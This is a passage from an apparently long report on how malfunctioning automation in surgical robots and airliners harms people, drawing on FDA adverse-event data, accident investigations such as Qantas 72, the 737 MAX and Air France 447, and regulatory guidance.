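A system error usually means that the robot's own monitoring has detected a fault it cannot correct and has put the robot into its safe state. On a da Vinci, the arms lock where they are. The team then has to work through a sequence like this one:

1. Staff read the error code. If the fault is recoverable, they clear it on the touchscreen and the surgeon carries on. Otherwise they may try a restart, usually after taking the instruments out of the patient.
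2. If the robot will not recover, the assistant at the bedside checks what each instrument is holding. When a gripper has locked shut on tissue, the assistant opens it by hand with a small release key.
3. The assistant withdraws the instruments, watching through the camera if it still works.
4. Staff undock the robot, which means detaching its arms from the tubes that pass through the patient's skin and rolling the machine away from the table.
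5. The surgeon leaves the console, scrubs, puts on a gown and gloves, and finishes by hand. For keyhole surgery, the surgeon can often use the same tubes. In an emergency, opening the patient is usually faster.

A practised team can undock the robot in about a minute, but they must then open the abdomen and find the damaged artery. If undocking takes one minute, the other steps take four, and the artery bleeds at 300 ml a minute, the patient has lost 1.5 litres by the time the artery is found, nearly a third of an adult's blood. While the robot works, the surgeon can press on the artery with an instrument until colleagues are ready to open the abdomen. After a robot failure, only the bedside assistant can press on it, often through a single tube.

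Most conversions are much calmer than this. Alemzadeh and colleagues collected studies from individual hospitals, in which malfunctions affected 3% of robotic operations on average and led to conversion in 0.9%. These rates are well above the national ones, partly because many malfunctions are never reported to the FDA.

One of the FDA reports describes an injury that followed a safe stop. During a heart or chest operation, an electronic component failed and the robot shut down, as its designers intended, with an error that staff could not clear. Instead of converting, the surgeon decided to continue with someone holding the camera by hand. The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide that kept the working space open escaped, and the patient was hurt. Alemzadeh and colleagues attribute the injury to the broken component, poor training for such errors and possibly the surgeon's decision.

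A discussion paper on FDAnews recommends backups and fail-safe designs for critical components. It also recommends that surgical teams train, as pilots do, for situations that stress both the user and the system. The training matters more for a failure like this one, in which the fail-safe worked.

### How malfunctions injure patients

Surgeons cut and seal tissue with electric current. In the common monopolar arrangement, the current flows from the tip of the instrument through the patient's body to a pad on the skin. An insulating cover keeps the current from leaving the instrument anywhere but the tip. If the cover tears, current can jump to the closest tissue, which may be outside the camera's view. In 2013, Intuitive warned hospitals that tiny cracks in some of its electrified scissors could let current escape.

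A small burn on the bowel may look harmless, then break open days later and leak the bowel's contents into the abdomen. A burnt ureter, the tube that drains a kidney, can scar shut, and the patient may lose the kidney if nobody notices. Alemzadeh and colleagues summarise an earlier review by Fuller and colleagues, which found 24 electrical injuries in 605 da Vinci reports. Nine of those patients needed surgery for their injuries. Stray current also burns patients in ordinary keyhole surgery, so the robot mainly adds new places for insulation to fail rather than a new kind of injury.

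When a piece of an instrument breaks off, the team has to stop and look for it, sometimes with an X-ray. Most of the harm comes from the search, because the patient spends longer under anaesthetic while the team moves instruments among healthy organs. A metal fragment left behind may never cause trouble, or it may irritate tissue or lead to an infection.

Robotic staplers can fail more abruptly. A stapler seals tissue with rows of staples and cuts between them, so if the blade moves but the staples do not form, it leaves a blood vessel or an end of bowel open. *Robotic stapler use* (Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna, 2021) describes reports to the FDA of misfires, staple lines that did not form and pieces that broke off. It attributes 31 complications since 2014 to stapler use, counting only those serious enough to need at least drug treatment or a transfusion. Nobody knows how many staplers surgeons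 fired in that time, so the risk per operation cannot be calculated from this figure.

Unintended movement is the failure most like the runaway wheelchair, but the 1,078 reports of unintended operation also cover instruments that switched on by themselves, instruments the robot did not recognise, and grippers that would not open or close. The published figures do not separate tools that moved without a command from tools that failed to respond to one, though the first could puncture an artery and the second might only waste time. The 52 injuries and two deaths in this category are therefore an upper limit on the reported harm from unintended movement, and the true number may be far lower.

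### Bone cuts outside the plan

Orthopaedic robots are more informative about shared control, because some of them can physically oppose the surgeon. In the newest analysis, *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, Rowe and Rowe (2026) read every adverse event report on robots and computer navigation for joint replacement that Australia's national regulator received from July 2012 to December 2025. There were 140 reports, 48 of which came in 2025.

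Forty-five reports concerned the Mako, whose arm resists moving the saw past a virtual boundary. In nine of these, the saw cut beyond the planned limits, in one case 1.5 to 3 mm deeper than intended although the boundary was active. A shifted bone map would produce this error, but so could a worn or badly calibrated arm, and the cause is seldom clear from the reports. In another case, staff discovered before any cutting that the patient's scan had been assigned to the wrong side of the body.

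Two Mako reports described an arm that locked inside the joint and locked again after a restart. In another report, the cutting burr came loose from its motor, kept spinning and gouged the thigh bone. A virtual boundary cannot prevent that, because the software controls the arm and the burr was no longer attached to the arm.

The ROSA robot shares control differently, holding a cutting guide in position while the surgeon saws. In 27 of the 46 ROSA reports, the bone removed did not match the plan. In one case the plan called for 9.5 mm and the surgeon measured 13 mm, although the system had confirmed the cut during the operation. An older navigation system from the same manufacturer only displays measurements. Eight of its 15 reports described latent failures, in which the screen showed a wrong result with no error message. In some cases the first sign of a problem came from a scan after the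 operation.

Between January and April 2025, the regulator also received 11 reports about one software fault in the handheld Navio and its successor, the Cori. The software failed to warn surgeons when a planned cut would notch the front of the thigh bone. Notching raises the risk that the bone will later break just above the new knee. Only one report described a consequence during surgery, a cut that went too far forward, which the surgeon smoothed by hand. Seven of the 11 reports arrived on the same day, which suggests that the manufacturer sent them as a batch. All 11 have the same cause, so they should not be counted as separate failures, but the fault could have affected every patient whose plan should have triggered the warning.

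A cut that is 3 mm too deep is permanent, because the bone under an implant does not grow back, but it does not necessarily disable the patient. A surgeon who notices the error can often compensate with a thicker plastic insert or a metal block. If the surgeon does not notice it, the joint may be left loose or the leg badly aligned, and the patient may need a second operation.

Rowe and Rowe caution against reading these proportions as risks. Manufacturers and other companies filed 137 of the 140 reports, and there are no reliable figures for how often surgeons use each robot. The mix of failures also differs between databases. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, examined 521 US reports on hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. Hardware failures during surgery made up 304 of the 546 events they identified (55.7%),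 whereas Rowe and Rowe did not find that hardware failures dominated in Australia. This contrast doesn't show that Australian robots are better built, because hip and knee surgery differ and so do the two countries' reporting rules.

The best evidence on lasting harm from traded control in surgery comes from ROBODOC, a bone-milling robot that surgeons in Germany used for thousands of hip replacements from the mid-1990s. In a randomised trial there, published in 2003, Honl and colleagues assigned 74 patients to the robot and 80 to surgery by hand. The system failed in 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18%), and the surgeons finished those by hand.

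Stopping the robotic operation was less harmful than completing it. Among the 61 patients whose robotic operation was completed, 11 later dislocated the new hip, compared with three of the 80 in the other group. Eight of the 61 needed another operation for repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp. When surgeons reopened the hips that had dislocated, they found a torn tendon in the muscle that steadies the pelvis during walking. The robot worked as designed and milled the bone accurately. The problem was more likely the access it required, since a plan based on the shape of the bone does not protect the muscle beside it.

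Many German patients sued. One case reached the Federal Court of Justice, which ruled in 2006. The patient's nerve was damaged during a ROBODOC operation in 1995, and she had lasting trouble with her leg. The court held that doctors who use a new method must tell patients it may carry unknown risks. She still lost, because nerve damage was a known risk of any hip replacement and her doctors had warned her about it. The ruling concerns consent and does not establish that the robot injured her.

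### How much of the harm comes from the machine

The main objection to using these records is that many people injured during robotic surgery would have been injured anyway, because surgery is dangerous and the patients are often ill. Manoucheri and colleagues reviewed 50 gynaecological injuries and deaths reported to the FDA between 2006 and 2012. According to a summary by Alemzadeh and colleagues, 65% had no direct connection with the robot, 21% came from operator error and 14% from technical failure.

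Alemzadeh and colleagues read 410 injury reports from before 2013 and found that 62% involved a device malfunction, which seems to contradict this. But a malfunction can be involved in an injury without causing it, and their sample covered every kind of surgery. Over the whole period, only 443 of the 1,391 injuries (32%) and five of the 144 deaths appear among the reports of technical problems. The drop from 62% probably reflects a surge in injury reports in 2013, when lawsuits and news coverage led people to report complications that had little to do with a malfunction.

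I think the most useful number here is the 448 deaths and injuries with a technical problem, about one for every 3,900 of the 1.75 million operations. That rate is too high if the malfunction often didn't contribute to the harm, and too low to the extent that hospitals and manufacturers left cases out. The objection is right that most reported deaths and injuries should not count as machine failures, but that doesn't mean machine failures injure nobody.

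Even in court, it is hard to establish whether a robot's failure caused a particular patient's injury. In 2005, a da Vinci in Pennsylvania displayed error messages during a prostate operation, and the team could not reposition its arms. The surgeon finished with ordinary keyhole instruments. The patient, Roland Mracek, later had erectile dysfunction and severe groin pain, both of which can follow any kind of prostate surgery. He sued Intuitive, but a federal court dismissed the case because he had no expert evidence that a defect in the robot had caused his injuries. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010.

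Using a robot can also contribute to a death when the robot works properly, and a count of malfunctions would not include such a death. In 2015, surgeons in Newcastle upon Tyne used a robot to repair a man's heart valve, and he died some days later. The 2018 inquest heard that the lead surgeon lacked training on the robot, that two experts who were there to advise had left partway through, and that the patient would probably have survived a conventional operation.

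The deaths are the least informative part of the FDA reports. Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed reports of 86 deaths. Reporters attributed half to the ordinary risks of surgery and 7% to staff mistakes, and gave no cause for 31%. At least 64 of the patients died after the operation. Deaths were about nine times as frequent in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in the other specialties (52.2 versus 5.7 per 100,000 operations). The greater risk of those operations could explain much of that difference, even if the robot worked equally well in both groups.

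### Comparison with surgery without a robot

Alemzadeh and colleagues point out that adverse event reports cannot show whether patients would do better without the robot, because the reports contain no comparable group who had surgery by hand. Randomised trials include such a group, and their results for keyhole surgery range from neutral to favourable for the robot. The ROLARR trial (2017) assigned 471 people with rectal cancer to robotic or ordinary keyhole surgery. Surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8.1% of the robotic operations and 12.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

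A larger Chinese trial, REAL (2022), with 1,171 patients and experienced robotic surgeons, found a clearer advantage for robotic surgery. Complications beyond the most minor ones affected 16.2% of patients after robotic surgery and 23.1% after ordinary keyhole surgery. Surgeons converted to open surgery in 1.7% of robotic cases and 3.9% of keyhole cases. Conversions in these trials had many causes, such as bleeding or difficult anatomy, and robot failures accounted for few of them.

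The FDA considers robotic devices safe and effective for certain procedures when surgeons have the right training, but it has not authorised any specifically for treating cancer. One reason for caution is a 2018 trial in which cervical cancer returned more often after keyhole surgery than after open surgery. Only about one in six of the keyhole patients had a robotic operation, so the trial is stronger evidence about keyhole surgery than about robots.

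A robot can therefore reduce complications overall and still injure patients who would have been fine without it. The overall result matters most to a patient choosing an operation, but those injuries also matter to an engineer, because better design might prevent them while keeping the benefit for other patients.

### More autonomy and greater distance

On 24 September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before selling a surgical robot (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). The 50-page document covers system stability, signal delay, control of instrument motion, video, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026). The first three topics relate directly to the malfunctions that stopped operations between 2000 and 2013.

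Medmarc, an insurer of device makers, explains in its post *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* that the FDA's draft applies to robots under a practitioner's direct control or supervision. The draft excludes autonomous robots and robots whose console is outside the operating room, though the FDA notes that some of the advice may be relevant to them.

The FDA's guidance on robotic surgery devices may still change. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked for narrower cybersecurity requirements and clearer rules on animal testing and simulation. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that surgical robots are among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

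The FDA held a public workshop on the excluded machines on 2 and 3 December 2026. Its notice, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to discuss their experience and how to weigh benefits against risks. By then the agency had authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*.

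An FDA official had set out the main concerns in August. In the slides for *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler (2026) warns that a machine may carry out an error "before the user can interrupt or override the system", which can leave the user no time to recover. Agler also lists the risks that clinicians will follow the machine when it is wrong, and that users will lose track of the patient's condition because they have less to do. Both would make users slower to detect an error and decide how to respond, when the machine has already left them less time.

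Adding autonomy to a surgical robot can also change what the manufacturer must show before selling it in the US. For many robots, the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Agler notes that a device with a new autonomous function may instead need premarket approval, which requires showing that the device itself is safe and effective. SAGES, a US society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, argues that regulators designed the current device classes for devices with fixed functions and that these classes suit systems with AI poorly.

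How much a failure matters depends on which task the machine has taken over. Agler's examples include Moon Surgical's Maestro, which recognises the surgeon's instruments in the video and moves the camera to keep a chosen one centred. If it follows the wrong instrument, the surgeon loses the view but can stop cutting. An error by a robot that does the cutting may be irreversible by the time anyone sees it.

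Robots have cut bone under supervision since ROBODOC's first patient in 1992. Soft tissue is harder because it moves and stretches, so a scan taken before the operation soon stops matching it. In 2025, a team at Johns Hopkins University had a robot clip and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders without a surgeon controlling it, and it succeeded every time. The organs were outside the body, so there was no breathing or bleeding. The lead author, Axel Krieger, thought it could take five to ten years for such a robot to reach human trials, according to Citeline's *Expert Panel On Surgical Robotics Expects Autonomous Systems To Democratize Surgery*. Eight successes are weak evidence about rare failures, since a robot that failed in one of every ten operations would have about a 43% chance of completing eight without a failure.

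In remote surgery, the surgeon stays in control but works from a console that is often hundreds of miles away, as Kelly (2026) describes in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* Sending a signal through 1,000 km of optical fibre adds a negligible delay of about 0.005 seconds, but the network and the video processing add more. If the total delay between a hand movement and the picture of its result is 0.2 seconds, a tool moving at 20 mm/s travels 4 mm before the surgeon sees it move, which would leave 1 mm of clearance in the earlier example of an artery 5 mm away.

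A lost connection during remote surgery is a more basic problem, because the surgeon at the console can't scrub in and finish by hand. The arms can lock, as they do after any system error, and staff at the bedside can free the instruments and undock. But someone in the operating room has to be able to complete the operation at short notice, without having steered any of it. If remote surgery is meant to reach hospitals that have no such surgeon, the patients it would help most also have the weakest backup.

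## Aircraft: automation that acts on false data or hands back control

An airliner carries two pilots who can finish the flight by hand, a backup that remote surgery may lack. Its recorders log the sensor readings, the pilots' inputs and the position of the control surfaces, often several times a second. Investigators can therefore work out whether the pilots or the automation was steering at each moment, which is rarely possible from reports on surgical robots.

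Qantas flight 72 and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft pitched down while their crews were flying by hand and software was also moving the tail, so these were failures of shared control. Air France 447 and JetBlue 1230 were failures of traded control, because the autopilot was flying when the trouble began.

### Qantas 72: protection against a stall that was not happening

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending false values. These units measure speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years, and the timeline below comes from its report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

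| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:40:26 | Unit 1 starts sending brief false values, or spikes, for every measurement |
| 12:40:28 | The autopilot disconnects, and warnings appear, most of them spurious |
| 12:42:27 | The flight computers command the nose down for less than two seconds; it drops to 8.4° below the horizon and the aircraft loses 650 feet |
| 12:45:08 | The computers command a second, milder dive, to 3.5° and a loss of 400 feet |
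| 12:54 | The crew declares an emergency after hearing of serious injuries |
| 13:32 | The aircraft lands at Learmonth, Western Australia |

The computers compared the angle of attack from all three units and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either differed greatly from the others, the computers held an earlier value for 1.2 seconds and then went back to the live average. A single short spike therefore did no harm, but a second spike exactly 1.2 seconds after the first went straight into the average. If the true angle was 2 degrees and unit 1 gave 50, the average would be 26 degrees, far beyond the point where a wing stalls, and envelope protection would push the nose down even though the wing was not stalling.

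The processor in unit 1 had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another. The ATSB never established why. It thought a software bug or electromagnetic interference was unlikely, and it lacked the evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip. The same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in 2006 without disrupting the flight.

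According to the ATSB's full investigation report, the captain pulled back on his stick at once, but the aircraft did not seem to respond at first. At the worst moment it was accelerating downwards at about 1.8 times gravity, so anyone without a seat belt accelerated towards the ceiling at 0.8 g. At that rate, a person with a metre of headroom hits the ceiling in about half a second. The aircraft had 37,000 feet in which to recover, but no pilot could have recovered it in time to help an unbelted passenger.

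At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured. Of these, 12 were seriously injured and hospitals treated another 39. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened, and the ATSB found that injuries were much more common and more severe among these passengers and people who were standing.

The official summary does not cover what happened to the injured after hospital, but two crew members have described lasting harm. The captain, Kevin Sullivan, left Qantas in 2016 and has written about his post-traumatic stress. A flight attendant, Fuzzy Maiava, told an Australian magazine in 2017 that his injuries had ended his working life. These are personal accounts rather than medical findings, but no official body appears to have collected better evidence.

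The ATSB judged the design flaw hazardous rather than catastrophic, because a worse outcome was very unlikely. This was the only known event of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, so the aircraft was within the limit for hazardous failures of one in 10 million flight hours. But a single event is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate had been one in 5 million hours, twice the limit, seeing only one event in 28 million hours would have been unlikely but possible.

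Airbus redesigned the calculation afterwards. Its reviews, simulations and tests in 1991 and 1992 had missed the flaw, as had the sensor manufacturer's safety analysis.

### The 737 MAX: one sensor and a repeated command

Qantas 72 dived for a couple of seconds at a time, while the software on the 737 MAX could repeat its command for as long as the false reading lasted.

The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to raise the nose at high angles of attack. To offset this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. When the measured angle of attack was too high, MCAS turned the stabiliser, the whole horizontal part of the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds to push the nose down.

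The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare them. Pilots could reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could act again.

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta at 06:20 on 29 October 2018. Indonesia's investigators found that its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. A stall warning began to shake the captain's control column at take-off and continued for almost the whole flight. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and for about six minutes the captain trimmed it back each time. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The stabiliser gradually moved nose down until the first officer was pulling on the column with a force of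 about 100 pounds. The recording ended just before 06:32, and all 189 people on board died.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The flight recorder readings in the preliminary report by Ethiopia's investigators show unusually clearly how the crew and the software countered each other's inputs. In these readings, a lower stabiliser number means more nose-down trim.

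| Local time | Event | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 08:38:44 | Just after take-off the two sensors diverge; the left one soon reads 74.5°, the right one about 15° | |
| 08:40:00 | MCAS trims nose down for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 08:40:12 | The captain trims nose up briefly | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| 08:40:20 | MCAS trims nose down again | 2.4 to 0.4 |
| 08:40:28 | The captain trims nose up for longer | 0.4 to 2.3 |
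| 08:40:35 | The first officer calls for the switches that cut power to the trim motor, and the captain agrees | about 2.3 |
| 08:41:54 | The first officer reports that turning the trim wheel by hand is not working | about 2.1 |
| 08:43:11 | With power evidently restored, the crew makes two very short nose-up inputs | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 08:43:20 | MCAS trims nose down for about five seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
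| 08:43:44 | The recording ends | |

In three bursts, MCAS moved the stabiliser 5.8 units nose down. The crew moved it back by 2.4.

The pilots' column moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the tail, while MCAS moved the entire horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that the elevators are attached to. The two effects add together, so a weighted average does not describe this form of arbitration, and the stabiliser's effect can be much greater. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back also stopped the electric trim from moving the stabiliser in the nose-down direction. Boeing bypassed that cut-off for MCAS because pilots would naturally be pulling back in the situation MCAS was designed for, so pulling harder could oppose the software but not stop it.

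The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the trim motor and landed at their destination. In its comments on Ethiopia's final report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued that existing procedures would have allowed the Ethiopian crew to recover too, and that the report included too little about the crew's performance. The Ethiopian crew left the engines near take-off power, and the rising speed increased the air load on the tail until the trim wheel was extremely hard to turn.

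The investigators also disagree about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian report attributes the failure to an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor's vane.

I think the earlier Lion Air flight is good evidence that recovery was possible, but not that an ordinary crew could be relied on to recover. That crew had a third pilot, who could watch without having to fly. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and had assumed in its safety case that pilots would respond correctly within a few seconds.

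The MAX accidents and Qantas 72 support different parts of the case that mid-task failures cause permanent harm. Nobody disputes that the harm on the MAX was permanent, but the crews had minutes to respond, and whether that was enough is debatable. The Qantas 72 pilots could not have acted in time to protect unbelted passengers, but the evidence that the injuries were permanent comes from personal accounts.

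Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020 with redesigned software. The new software compares both sensors and stays inactive if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome its input with the column.

### Air France 447: an autopilot that disconnects

Flight computers can leave an aircraft in danger when they stop acting on conflicting sensor data. On Air France 447, the crew lost control within a minute of the computers doing so.

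The aircraft, another Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings stopped agreeing. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the rest in its 2012 final report. In seconds from the disconnection:

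- **0:** The autopilot disconnects. The flight computers also switch to a mode that no longer prevents a stall. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat takes over and pulls the nose up.
- **46:** The aircraft has climbed steeply, losing speed. The stall warning sounds and continues for 54 seconds. The co-pilot applies full power and goes on pulling back.
- **97:** The captain returns. The aircraft is back at about 35,000 feet, but it has stalled and is falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute.
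- **263:** The recording ends as the aircraft hits the Atlantic. Everyone on board dies.

The original fault made the left-hand airspeed display wrong for only 29 seconds, and all the displays were working again after about a minute. If the co-pilot had kept the nose angle and engine power roughly unchanged, the aircraft would have kept flying level until the ice cleared. The BEA had studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise, and all of those crews kept control.

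The stall warning then misled the crew. It depended on angle-of-attack readings, which the computers treated as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. Deep in the stall, the measured speed fell that low and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot correctly eased the nose down, the measured speed rose and the warning came back, and pulling up again could silence it.

The A330 on Qantas 72 acted on a false reading and dived. The A330 on Air France 447 instead detected that its readings conflicted and abruptly handed control to a crew that did not understand what the aircraft was doing. Using the best two sensors out of three would not have helped there, because ice affected several pitot tubes at once.

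The Air France crew had more time to respond than a crew that receives control near the ground. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* describes a concern that the automated flight guidance may disengage during an aborted landing. An aircraft sinking at 1,000 feet a minute from 500 feet would reach the ground in 30 seconds, and the pilots would already be busy raising the nose, adding power and retracting the flaps.

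### JetBlue 1230: a fault with no settled cause

At 17:48 UTC on 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth, clear air at 35,000 feet. The BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* cites preliminary data showing that the uncontrolled movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa.

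Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary text as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site for accident records. A month after the event, Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) incorrectly stated that nobody was hurt.

In this case, the aircraft's automation both caused the unintended dive and ended it. JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026), identifies one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) as the cause. These computers move the surfaces that raise or lower the nose and bank the wings. The autopilot stayed on throughout. The dive probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to the other. Relying on a backup carries a risk, since the changeover itself can disturb the flight.

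Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus told operators to replace a recent version of the ELAC software, L104, with the earlier L103+. EASA and the FAA made this mandatory the same day, and the FAA (2026) sent its order to all known US owners and operators. Airlines had to make the change before an aircraft's next flight after 29 November, except for short flights without passengers to a repair base. About 6,000 aircraft needed the change, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). For most, reloading the old software took a few hours, but Fortune reported that about 1,000 older jets needed new hardware.

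The order was so urgent because the failure, which bruised 22 people, could have killed everyone on board. The current version, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), warns that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure.

Airbus attributed the weakness to solar flares, which can send particles through a computer chip and change a stored 0 to a 1. Safety-critical computers normally cope with this, and *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes two common defences. Several computers can do the same calculation and outvote a wrong answer, or the software can keep three copies of each critical value and restore a corrupted one from the others. Daniels, who helped write the software for the A380's landing gear, guesses that L104 added a function that other computers did not cross-check and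 whose data the software did not protect well enough. Airbus has not published enough to test this.

Official statements have been more cautious than the headlines about solar radiation. EASA calls an ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention the sun. The NTSB's preliminary text, published in January 2026, refers to a concern about the ELAC's software design in equally tentative terms. Its investigators have not confined the inquiry to the ELAC. They also removed other components and later brought in the German sensor maker Northrop Grumman LITEF as an adviser.

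The investigation has not yet reached a final finding on the cause. EASA's directive of 8 July 2026 keeps the ban on L104 in the affected configuration but permits L103+ and newer Airbus-approved ELACs. As far as anyone knows, the affected aircraft can therefore fly safely before the cause is confirmed.

### An A320 that lost its hydraulics

Another A320 upset, on 4 August 2026, looked similar at first. Air India flight 2379, from Phuket to Delhi, was cruising at 36,000 feet when it rose 372 feet and then fell to 292 feet below its assigned altitude. Medical staff at Delhi treated 24 people, four of them for serious injuries.

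The evidence so far points to the hydraulics rather than the control software. According to the *Preliminary Report* (2026) from India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB), the flight-control system detected the loss of one hydraulic system at 04:02:43 UTC and of the other two at 04:02:47. The autopilot disconnected a second later. The first of the three systems recovered at about 04:02:52, and the others followed within seconds.

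The pilots of an Air India A320 could not move the elevators or ailerons for about four seconds, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Air India A320 briefly lost key flight controls, Airbus analysis shows* (2026). The first officer pushed the stick fully forward, with no direct response. No rule for choosing between the pilot's command and the computer's would have helped in those seconds, even one that let the pilot overrule the software, because neither command could move the surfaces.

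Nobody has yet explained how three separate hydraulic systems could fail at almost the same time and then recover. Airbus asked for tests of the hydraulics and the pressure sensors and switches, with possible checks of the wiring. If the pressure was normal and the computers reacted to false readings, the accident would resemble Qantas 72 more than it now seems to.

### How often crews lose control

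A loss of control in flight occurs when an aircraft departs from the path its crew intends and the crew cannot bring it back in time. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) counted 37.7 million flights in 2023 and 40.6 million in 2024. Two passenger airliners crashed after a loss of control in those years, or about one in 39 million flights. Yeti Airlines 691 crashed in Nepal, killing 72 people, and Voepass 2283 crashed in Brazil, killing 62.

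Those crashes were two of the eight fatal accidents (25%) in IATA's figures for the two years, but they caused 134 of the 316 deaths on board (42%). People often survive when an aircraft runs off a runway but rarely when it falls out of control from any height.

Both crashes involved ATR 72 turboprops, which have conventional controls without Airbus-style envelope protection, and neither started with faulty control software. In Nepal, a pilot moved the wrong levers, which left both propellers producing no thrust. In Brazil, the aircraft stalled while flying in icing conditions.

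Two years is too short to establish a stable rate. The MAX crashes alone killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In February 2018, Saratov Airlines 703 crashed near Moscow with 71 people on board after its crew left the heating for the airspeed tubes switched off. As the tubes iced up, the displayed speed fell, and the crew pushed the nose down into a dive. After similar false readings on Air France 447, a co-pilot had pulled the nose up.

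Automation can also contribute to a crash without commanding a sudden maneuver. In January 2021, a Sriwijaya Air 737 was climbing out of Jakarta when its automatic throttle reduced power on the left engine but not on the right. The imbalance slowly turned the aircraft, and the crew did not notice until it had rolled steeply. All 62 people on board died.

Control software rarely fails across the industry as a whole, but a single design can still have a serious problem. The MAX had two fatal crashes in fewer than a million flights before it was grounded, a rate of more than two per million. The rate of catastrophic MCAS failures was hundreds of times the one-in-a-billion limit. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that an unmodified fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, until the Ethiopian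 crash.

### The accidents that automation prevents

Airline flying is extremely safe, and it became safer as it became more automated. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that passengers faced about one death per 13.7 million boardings from 2018 to 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. The rate from 1968 to 1977 was one per 350,000. Some of that improvement came from better engines, radar, weather forecasts and training rather than from automation.

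Airbus's regular accident statistics allow a closer comparison for envelope protection. Airbus groups jets by generation, and the fourth generation consists of those with fly-by-wire controls and envelope protection. In recent editions, it has reported that this generation's rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is at least three-quarters lower than the previous generation's. Airbus sells such aircraft and has an interest in the result. The newer jets also differ in age, other safety equipment and the airlines that fly them, but the gap is so large that these differences would need a strong combined effect to explain all of it.

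Envelope protection can help pilots in an emergency. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549, an A320, shortly after take-off from New York, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. Everyone survived. Near the water, the captain was flying slowly and pulling the stick far back. The NTSB noted that envelope protection let him pull it all the way back without risking a stall. The US Air Force has also fitted its F-16 fighters with protective software, which takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It has saved about a dozen pilots, at least one of whom was unconscious.

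The Air France 447 crash supports the case for envelope protection, which would have kept the A330 from stalling if it had still been working. AirAsia flight 8501, an A320, crashed in similar circumstances in December 2014. Its crew tried to clear a recurring fault by cutting power to the flight computers, which disconnected the autopilot and removed the stall protection. The aircraft climbed steeply and stalled, and 162 people died.

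These successes are much harder to count than the failures. If software stops a pilot from stalling, the flight usually lands and nobody publishes a report. Airlines collect recorder data from routine flights and could search it for every time envelope protection limited a pilot's input. Someone would still have to judge how many of those flights would otherwise have crashed, since many pilots would have eased off the stick by themselves.

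## Electric wheelchairs: unwanted movement, failure to stop and missed obstacles

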